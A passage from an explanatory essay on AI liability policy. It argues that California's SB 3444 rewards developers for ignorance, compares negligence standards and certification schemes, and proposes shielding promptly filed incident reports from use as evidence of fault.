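| Ordinary negligence | The developer, if it was careless | The developer, if it was careless |

Under SB 3444, a court might infer from such a poor plan that the developer knew about the danger. But if nobody at the company had examined the plan's weaknesses, the developer could argue that it had merely been careless, and the families would get nothing from it. This rewards ignorance, because a developer that commissions a critical review of its plan and then does nothing is easier to call reckless than one that never commissioned a review.

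Under Ball's scheme, a competent certifier would reject the plan, and the developer could be sued for ordinary negligence. If a lax certifier accepted it, the families would probably have to prove gross negligence. They might succeed with a plan this bad, but most inadequate plans would be less obviously bad.

Under ordinary negligence law, following an honest plan is no defence if the plan was unreasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Similarly, a few weeks of expert testing would cost little compared with 150 lives. The developer would probably have to pay damages, as far as its assets allowed.

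### Whether lawsuits reduce disclosure

Kierans and colleagues argue that transparency and liability can support each other. Published plans give courts evidence of which precautions were feasible. If four developers describe weeks of testing by biologists, a fifth can't easily claim that a 50-question test was the best anyone could do. Documentation can also protect careful companies. The paper cites research on nuclear security, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, suggesting that thorough records of how an operator manages risk could reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

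Disclosure can become a formality when nobody judges whether the precautions are adequate. Kierans and colleagues give the example of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. SB 3444 would encourage something similar by protecting any developer whose plan covered the right topics.

They are open to some bargains, however. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI companies, and that a cap on liability, like the one for American nuclear plants, could encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards. Unlike SB 3444, these arrangements would guarantee that victims still receive some compensation and that an outside body checks the company's practices.

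The main argument against combining disclosure with liability is that developers who fear lawsuits will disclose less. Suppose a frank incident report would raise a developer's chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit from 2% to 10%. Reporting would then cost it an expected $40 million, far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report. Developers can also legally protect themselves by writing vaguer plans, running fewer tests or keeping fewer records.

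Fear of lawsuits discourages developers from disclosing problems. This is a serious problem, but SB 3444 would do little to solve it. The bill doesn't require incident reports, which are probably the disclosures that this fear suppresses most. It also wouldn't protect developers from suits over smaller incidents like the Hugging Face attack, so they would still have a reason to hide those. And because the protection depends on developers following their own plans, it gives them another reason to promise little.

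A better bargain would bar victims from using a promptly filed incident report as evidence of fault, but still let them sue over the developer's conduct and rely on its logs and employees' testimony. Safety plans would remain admissible, because courts need them to judge which precautions were feasible. California has taken a small step in this direction by exempting incident reports from its public-records law, though a victim might still obtain the company's own copy during a lawsuit. Barring the use of reports to prove fault would deprive victims of some evidence, but a report that revealed a break-in the victim hadn't noticed would make a lawsuit possible.
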